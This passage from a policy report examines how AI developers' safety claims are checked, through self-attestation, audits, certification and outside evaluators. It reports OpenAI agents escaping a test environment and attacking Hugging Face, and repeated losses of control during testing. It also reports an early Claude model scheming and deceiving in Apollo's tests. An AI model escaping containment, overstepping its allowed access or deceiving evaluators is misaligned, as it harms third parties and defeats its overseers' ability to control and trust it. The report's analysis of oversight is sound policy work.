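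SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. A safety researcher could use these protections to reveal a test result that the company left out of its published summary.

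California's SB 53 does not give officials a routine right to inspect models or repeat tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning for stronger federal rules, but it describes the gap accurately. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

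New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which could give New York more expertise to question developers' reports. But it has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. Published safety frameworks are also central to bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

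An early dispute over SB 53 showed that a company can defend itself by citing ambiguity in rules it wrote. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

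A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November under state unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by promising that it tested experimental models under strict control. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint, it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

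No court has ruled on these allegations, but the case shows two limits of incident reporting. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. SB 53 also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that an attack that hurt nobody falls outside this definition.

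### Defence contractors grade their own cybersecurity

The Pentagon has relied on self-attestation in cybersecurity for much longer. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. A contractor starts with 110 points, subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, and enters the result in a government database. In 2019 the department's inspector general examined a group of contractors and found that they had not consistently implemented the required protections.

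The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would gradually add outside checks. Phase I began in November 2025 and still uses self-assessments. From 10 November 2026, Phase II would have required many contractors to get a certificate from an accredited private assessor. Over the following two years, government assessors were to examine contractors at the highest level, and CMMC was to cover all defence contracts (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

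On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) suspended Phase II and kept the self-assessments. Under a companion memo, officials were to remove the outside-certification requirements from new solicitations and existing contracts (Byte Back, 2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. There was also a shortage of assessors. Experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme needed thousands of them and had only about 100.

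SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's reform task force received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. Most responses came from contractors, who would have had to pay for the certificates. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), a former chief information officer of the department argued against loosening the standard. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the programme remains in Phase I.

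Contractors have doubts about their own scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, which still leaves a typical contractor at least a dozen requirements short. Over the same period, the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89 to 65 per cent.

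The survey took place in May, before the suspension, so the suspension cannot explain the drop. Contractors may have begun preparing for an outside assessor and found problems they had missed. If so, the prospect of an outside check was already improving the self-assessments. The survey cannot confirm this, because nobody compared the scores with the contractors' actual security.

The strongest evidence of overstatement comes from individual cases under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC, a maker of defence and aerospace equipment, agreed in November to pay $13 million. The government alleged that ILC had claimed payment between 2018 and 2024 while knowing it did not meet its contracts' cybersecurity requirements, and that it had stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company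 without proper safeguards. ILC's parent company, which bought part of the business in 2024, said it had fixed the problems and settled without admitting liability.

ILC's former director of cybersecurity started the case and will receive $2.35 million, about 18 per cent of the settlement. The law offers these rewards because an insider often knows about a false statement long before the government does. Even so, the alleged failures lasted for years. Settlements like this can't show how common overstatement is, because they include only companies that somebody reported or investigated.

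### An error rate that hospitals could not check

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000 (a hallucination is a false or misleading output). At least four large Texas hospitals used the product. After an investigation, the state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

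A rate that low is very hard to confirm. By the calculation used earlier for rare errors, an evaluator would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 per cent confident in the claim. If the true rate were ten times worse, or one in 10,000, a hospital that carefully checked 1,000 summaries would still have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no severe errors. The hospital would also need to know which errors Pieces counted as severe, because a company could lower its rate by defining "severe" more narrowly.

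Pieces and Texas settled in September 2024. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must explain what any advertised measure of its AI's accuracy means and how it calculated the figure (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and harmful uses. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could end the agreement after one year on request, and that the state's press release had misrepresented the agreement.

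The disclosure rule is useful because a hospital that knows the definition and method can try to repeat the measurement. But the agreement lets Pieces skip this disclosure if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support its claims. Hospitals would then have to trust an auditor that the vendor chose, and might never see the definition. The settlement did not establish the true error rate, so it does not prove that Pieces lied. It does show that a vendor can persuade buyers with a precise number for some time before anyone with legal power asks how the vendor calculated it.

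### The case for accepting a company's word

The strongest practical argument for self-attestation is that a rule can require more outside checks than qualified people can perform. Under CMMC, if thousands of contractors need certificates from about 100 assessors, some with good security will miss contracts while they wait. Assessors may also raise their prices or rush their work. AI evaluation has a similar shortage of expertise, so requiring an outside assessment of every hiring tool could leave fewer evaluators for the most dangerous models.

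Cost matters most to small companies, which have to spread a fixed fee over fewer sales. The defence evidence is mixed. In the CyberSheath survey, contractors budgeted an average of $155,204 a year for compliance with the cybersecurity rules, and 77 per cent called their budget about right or more than enough. But an average can hide hardship among the smallest firms, and the survey would not include companies that had already left defence work.

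Self-attestation is also fast and flexible. A developer can update its statement with each new version of a model, whereas an outside certificate may describe a version that customers no longer use. Davies similarly considers CMMC too focused on a contractor's security at a single moment. A developer that finds a better test can adopt it without waiting for a standards committee. This flexibility is valuable while nobody agrees on the best way to measure AI risks, but it also gives the developer more freedom to choose a test it will pass.

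### What makes a false statement risky

These advantages depend on companies having a good reason to tell the truth. The table shows what a company is asked to state under each arrangement and what could happen if the statement is false.

| Arrangement | What the company states | How a false statement could come to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU internal control, from December 2027 | The system meets the Act's requirements | Authorities demand the file; buyers test the stated accuracy | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; lower limits for small companies |
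| SB 53 | The company follows its own published framework | Whistleblowers, incident reports, state investigations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company follows its own published framework | Incident reports, questions from the new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Defence cybersecurity | A score based on 110 requirements | Government checks, whistleblowers who can share the proceeds | Up to three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim |
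| Pieces agreement | Any advertised accuracy figure, with its definition and method | Hospitals repeat the measurement, or the state investigates | None for the original claims; the state can go to court over a breach |

California's penalty looks too small to change a large developer's decisions by itself. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The EU could fine a company with €500 million in turnover up to €15 million. SB 53 allows a separate penalty for each violation, and a lawsuit may hurt a developer's reputation more than the fine does, but a developer racing to release a model could still decide the risk is worth taking.

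A larger fine would achieve little if nobody was likely to discover the falsehood. Suppose that an authority checks 2 per cent of companies at random each year and that every check uncovers any false statement. A company that keeps up a false statement for six years, about as long as ILC allegedly did, has a

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11 per cent

chance of getting caught. If the authority checked 10 per cent of companies a year, the chance would rise to about 47 per cent. During the CMMC pause, the Pentagon is keeping some government-led evaluations alongside the self-assessments. Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) warns contractors that their legal exposure has, if anything, become sharper, because their own scores are now the main means of enforcement. Whistleblowers raise the odds of detection further, and the False Claims Act gives them a financial reason to come forward. SB 53 protects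 employees who report a violation but does not pay them a share of the penalty.

Stronger enforcement can also make statements less useful. A court could tell if a developer had broken a promise to stop training when a model passes a particular test, but almost any response would satisfy a promise only to take "appropriate measures". Because developers write their own commitments, heavier penalties under SB 53 could push them towards vaguer frameworks. The Pentagon's 110 requirements limit this problem because the government decides what to measure and the contractor reports only the result. An AI law could do the same for the few risks that already have a reliable test, and let developers choose their methods for the rest.

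## Which AI rules require an outside certifier or auditor?

Few AI rules require an outside certifier or auditor, and most of those that do have not taken effect. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023. The EU will require a certifier for certain high-risk systems from December 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. Other recent measures are voluntary, are still in draft, or regulate only the auditors.

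### Four kinds of outside check

Companies and lawmakers use "third-party assurance" for four activities that answer different questions.

| Activity | What the outsider examines | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying a management system | The company's policies and procedures | ISO/IEC 42001 | How any particular model behaves |
| Certifying a product | One system, for a stated purpose | EU notified bodies | Other uses, and later versions until someone reviews them |
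| Auditing a developer | Whether the company obeys the law and keeps its own commitments | Illinois SB 315 | Whether those commitments were strict enough |
| Licensing auditors | The auditor's skill and independence | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Everything about the developer, until somebody hires the auditor |

Any of the first three would let a vendor truthfully tell the hospital in the earlier example that it has "third-party assurance", but only product certification would directly address how well the X-ray model finds tumours.

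### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation first decides which of its products and departments the management system will cover. It then assesses the risks, considers how its AI could affect people, and chooses controls from an annex of 38, explaining any it leaves out. The controls include checking data quality, keeping records, and verifying and validating AI systems.

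A certifier reads the organisation's documents and then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. It adds to the general standard for management-system certifiers, including what auditors must know about AI and how to work out the time an audit needs. The general standard bars certifiers from advising clients on the systems they certify. Staff who gave a client such advice normally wait two years before auditing that client.

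A 42001 certificate is useful evidence that a company has a process for testing its models and dealing with failures. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy, and the certifier does not have to run the model. One vendor could aim to detect 80 per cent of tumours and another 95 per cent, and both could get the same certificate if they followed their procedures and recorded the results.

The assessment firm Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. The certificate covers how Anthropic manages its AI work, but not how often its model Claude gives dangerous answers.

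Some private schemes combine a review of procedures with tests of the product. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering that pairs SOC 2, a security examination, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance.

The EU asked European standards bodies for a separate standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, because 42001 leaves an organisation a lot of freedom to set its own objectives. The separate standard concentrates on risks to people's health, safety and rights.

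### When the EU requires a notified body

The AI Act requires a notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated, in two situations. The first is when the AI is part of a product that already needs a notified body under another EU law. For example, the X-ray model would normally need one under the medical device rules, and the same body would check the AI Act's requirements as part of that assessment.

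The second situation arises when the provider of a biometric system, such as software that identifies people from their faces or infers their emotions, has not fully applied the EU's official standards or specifications, or when none exist. If the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

The second requirement may affect fewer companies over time. Once official standards exist, biometric providers that follow them can choose internal control, so the outside check will mainly affect providers that depart from the standards. This gives companies a good reason to follow them, but nobody outside the company has to confirm that it did so correctly before the product goes on sale.

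For biometric systems, the notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical file. It can examine the training and test data. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters.

These powers address the weakness in the PIP breast implant case, where the certifier never tested an implant. A notified body can also refuse a certificate, which keeps the system off the EU market. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years. The notified body must review changes to the system that could affect its compliance.

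The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They and their assessment staff may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement. But the provider chooses and pays its notified body, except where a public authority does the assessment.

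### Outside evaluators in the EU's code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them for "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, but the Act does not require an outsider to do this. The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary compliance guide that the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further.

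Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and adequate security, and developers must give them enough access, information and time. Developers also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a suitable assessment, or if it started looking early and still found no qualified evaluator. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to search. A developer that finds no evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

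Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Repeating a full evaluation after every minor update would waste scarce experts' time, and a shortage of evaluators should not let the few available block every release. However, the developer makes the first judgement in each case. It largely decides whether a model is similar to an earlier one, using evidence it produced, and whether the evaluators who responded to its call were good enough. The Commission can challenge these judgements, but probably only after the model is on the market.

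A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### Illinois will audit the largest developers

Illinois has gone further than any other US state by requiring an annual independent audit. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers. The other two states do not require such an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

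Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, each developer above those thresholds must publish a framework for limiting catastrophic risks, much as SB 53 already requires. Each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework and disclosure rules.

The law requires an audit of the company's compliance, although press coverage has described it as an audit of AI models, as in the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests and acted on the results as promised. The auditor may need to examine the tests closely, but does not have to repeat them or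 decide whether the company's risk limits are safe.

An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise even when experts disagree about how to measure the underlying risk, as they often do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An annual audit of a company's conduct also stays relevant when the company replaces a model, whereas a product certificate may not. But an auditor could give a clean report to a company that faithfully followed a weak framework.

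The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets, but a ban on notes makes it harder for the auditor to support a disputed finding and for a reviewer to check the auditor's work.

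The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also list the people who worked on the audit, explain the methods, disclose any conflicts of interest, and be signed by the lead auditor. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why.

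The developer redacts the report, and the law entitles state officials only to the redacted version. A separate clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to obtain some. Without the full version, the attorney general would struggle to tell whether a developer had removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

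A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it breaks its own framework. An honest audit report could give the state evidence for a penalty, so a developer has some reason to prefer a lenient auditor or a vague framework. The audit is also weaker because the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and a bad report does not stop the developer from releasing a model.

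### California will regulate auditors

California took nearly the opposite approach in September 2026, when it passed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them.

SB 813 covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in AI risk. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognising IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must describe their qualifications, benchmarks and methods. Recognised IVOs must report every year on their methods and on any funding changes that could affect their independence. The agency's advisory working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

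The law expressly says that no company has to use an IVO to develop or operate AI in California. A company that does use one gets only a modest legal benefit. If someone sues it over harm from its AI, a court can consider an audit done under the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit in California must be registered, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). IVO status, by contrast, is optional. The public can report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state can investigate and remove them.

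SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A researcher who tests a public model for bias and publishes the results would probably not be doing a covered audit. A registration rule that covered such researchers could have discouraged the evaluators who depend least on developers.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) for a pilot in which they assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Kalkar and colleagues report that participation is voluntary and that companies can use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. That benefit could attract companies, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. How the state chooses and supervises the IVOs will therefore matter a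 great deal.

Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license IVOs. Its legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and contributed to the Illinois and California bills.

### How strict are the tests of independence?

The Illinois and California laws all let the developer pay its examiner but differ on other conflicts of interest. The table applies these laws to five situations.

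| Situation | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit firm owns shares in the developer | Barred | State must consider how the firm manages the conflict | Barred if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| The fee depends on a good result | Barred | Barred | Same general test |
| The audit firm helped to write the developer's safety framework | Not expressly barred | State must consider whether the firm is free of the developer's control | Same general test |
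| The lead auditor is negotiating for a job with the developer | Not expressly barred, but the report must disclose conflicts | State must consider how the firm manages the conflict | Barred during the audit |
| The lead auditor left the developer six months ago | Not expressly barred, but the report must disclose conflicts | State must consider how the firm manages the conflict | Same general test |

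Illinois has the strictest ownership rule, which bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The law does not define "financial interest". The term plainly covers shares, but a court might have to decide whether it covers a large consulting contract.

The Illinois law also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, such standards stop firms from checking their own work, so this phrase could fill several of the gaps in the table. But accountants developed those standards for company accounts, and the law does not specify which ones apply to an audit of AI safety.

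AB 1405 is the only one of the three with a specific rule about moving between auditor and developer, and legislators weakened that rule before passing the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars an auditor from seeking or accepting a job with the company while working on the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job there as soon as the audit is finished, unless the general test on conflicts or the state's later regulations prevent it.

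The softer rule avoids shrinking an already small field of experts, but a shorter waiting period, or one that covered only the lead auditor, might have been a better compromise.

AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants from some of its independence and reporting requirements under certain conditions, because the California Board of Accountancy already supervises them. This avoids duplicate oversight, but the board's staff are experts in accounting, and some of the complaints they investigate may depend on how someone tested a model.

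### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals would combine the approaches of Illinois and California by requiring audits and licensing the auditors. Neither had become law by October 2026, the date of a comparison by Kalkar and colleagues.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed by the Department of Commerce would carry out the assessments and verify that developers were limiting catastrophic risks.

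The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is at an earlier stage. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released it in June as a discussion draft, to get comments before formally introducing a bill. It would also require an audit every six months. CAISI, the government centre that tested DeepSeek's model, would license the auditors. The draft would override some state AI laws.

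Under the draft, people could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct. This would help small evaluation groups enter the market, since a single lawsuit over an AI disaster could bankrupt them. But it would also protect a careless IVO. A Paris court found TÜV Rheinland negligent for its work on PIP's breast implants, and a similar claim against an IVO would probably fail under this rule.

If Congress passes an audit requirement, developers may not have to undergo two sets of audits. The Illinois law lets a developer comply by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent, as long as that rule requires independent audits at least as demanding as those in Illinois. Congress could still override the state law.

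### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety agreement with President Trump at the White House. The agreement is voluntary, though *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it was described as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

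Each company made four commitments:

- to put technical safety controls on its models
- to have an internal team monitor risks and deal with problems
- to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work
- to have an independent committee of its board oversee the findings and the company's response.

The accord originally set no dates, but the White House published a timetable in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the full timetable.

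| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

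The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. This order could work well if the auditors help identify missing controls early, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking its own work. The timetable has no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Desai objects mainly that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. One might give an expert group full access and let it publish its findings. The other might hire the consulting firm that designed its controls, limit the audit to a few of those controls and announce a favourable result.

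Desai has a commercial interest in this argument because the rules she wants, including accreditation where appropriate, would favour established firms like hers. A strict definition might exclude some of the most skilled model evaluators, which are small research groups that have never worked as accredited auditors. She accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks. But the accord could have required companies to disclose their auditor's financial ties and the scope of its work without deciding which profession was better qualified.

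When the White House published the deadlines, Anthropic had already hired Accenture and OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. If these arrangements count, the two companies may be able to meet the auditor deadline without doing anything new. The accord could matter more for companies without such arrangements, and it would bring in auditors a year before the Illinois law does. A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty, so pressure to comply has to come from the White House, customers and the press.

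### New York City's record with hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated tools for bias within the year before they use them to help choose candidates for jobs or promotions. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city that they use the tool.

The city's definition of independence is more specific than the Illinois one in some respects. An auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it must not have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct financial interest in either. The vendor may commission one audit and share it with its customers, so it can still choose and pay the auditor.

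The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the most successful group. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is

28 ÷ 40 = 0.70.

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and still comply, though a rejected candidate could use the published figure in a discrimination lawsuit. The audit does not have to examine whether the tool picks good employees or treats older or disabled applicants fairly.

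Lucas Wright and colleagues report in *Null Compliance* (2024) that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools. Others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools, because the city's rules apply only if a tool largely determines the decision or outweighs the other factors. An employer whose recruiters glance at a score along with everything else can conclude that it needs no audit, and an outsider cannot check. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either that an employer had ignored the law or that the law did not apply.

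The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, the operators misdirected 75 per cent of them.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The staff did not prove that each company had broken the law, but the large difference suggests that the city missed much that it could have found without waiting for complaints.

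Relying on complaints was particularly unsuitable here because candidates who never receive a notice may not know that software scored them. The employers that comply least are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

Skipped audits should be easier to spot in Illinois. The state's law covers only a few very large companies, which cannot easily claim that they do not train AI models. From January 2027, these companies must file annual disclosure statements with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then compare that list with the audit reports on the companies' websites.

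## How independent are the evaluators of the most capable models?

Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028, and Congress has not passed either federal proposal. For now, US developers usually decide which outsiders may examine a model before its release and what they may see. A small group of non-profits, companies and government institutes does this work. All of them need something from the developers, even the ones that refuse developers' money.

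### METR and Apollo Research

METR, a California non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting on their own, discloses a lot about its funding. It does not accept payment from developers for its assessments, and it declines donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million from other donors over six months in 2026.

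METR does accept free credits for running developers' models. It used about $400,000 of them during a six-day investigation at OpenAI. That is roughly 0.6 per cent of those commitments, so METR could probably have paid for the credits itself. But it depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which donors' money cannot buy. Adan and colleagues treat the ability to keep assessing over time as a separate condition of independence, and METR can meet that condition only while developers keep inviting it back.

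Under METR's usual terms, a developer may remove non-public information from a report. METR may then disclose the removal and whether its findings depend on the missing material. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) commented on each of Anthropic's five redactions. It judged that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought one label should have mentioned operational security as well as public safety.

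Readers have to trust METR's judgement about passages they cannot see. Some of METR's ties may also be private, because its confidentiality policy covers its funding and its relationships with developers as well as developers' secrets. The policy has six levels, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026).

METR has criticised a developer despite these terms. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

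Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. Its findings often reach the public through a developer's system card, so the developer controls the context in which they appear. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's advice not to release an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived too readily in tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this advice, but it had already changed the version in question. A developer would find it much harder to publish the same advice about a product it was about to sell.

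### Companies that sell evaluations

Commercial evaluators usually charge the developer whose model they test. One of them, Irregular, tests models' hacking abilities for leading developers and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. The funding makes it less dependent on any single contract, but its investors presumably expect it to win more contracts from the same few developers.

Evaluators and developers can also have personal ties. Zico Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a company that runs contests to break AI models' safeguards, and joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. OpenAI has used Gray Swan's contests to test its models. A financial auditor with the same tie to a company could not audit it. Nothing suggests that Kolter's tie changed a result, though, and a board member who knows how safeguards fail is valuable.

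### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A developer's money can compromise an evaluator even if nobody alters a score. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems kept mostly private so that models could not learn the answers. The best models at the time solved less than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent.

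That same day Epoch AI revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, responded in January 2025 that the contract had prevented the group from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's launch. He accepted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a holdout set to check for such training. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said the group could not vouch for it before running its own test.

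OpenAI could have kept its promise and still gained an advantage. A team that can see a test's questions and answers can learn which kinds of problems its model fails, choose training methods that help with them, and adjust the software around the model. Competing developers could do none of this, so their scores were not fully comparable with OpenAI's.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's score might have been higher because OpenAI used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap between the two scores therefore does not show that o3 had memorised answers.

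A later test gave evidence against memorisation, at least for a newer model. Epoch AI added 50 harder problems to the benchmark and kept 20 of them from OpenAI. When it tested GPT-5.2 Pro in early 2026, the model solved 10 of those 20 but only five of the 28 private problems that OpenAI could see. If OpenAI's access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. The samples are small and cannot settle what happened with o3, but unlike a verbal promise, a holdout set like this gives readers something to check.

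Epoch AI's main failure was inadequate disclosure. It had designed the problems with outside mathematicians and kept the right to run its own tests, but readers believed that no developer had a stake in the benchmark from its release until o3's announcement six weeks later.

### Government institutes in the UK and the US

The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million of public money. It does not need developers' fees, and it has enough technical staff to run demanding tests itself. However, the government set it up without legal power to make developers hand over a model. The institute describes itself as a source of evidence, not a regulator, and does not declare any model safe. It keeps some of its methods secret so that developers cannot prepare for them. It publishes selected results, leaving out commercially sensitive material and material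 relevant to national security.

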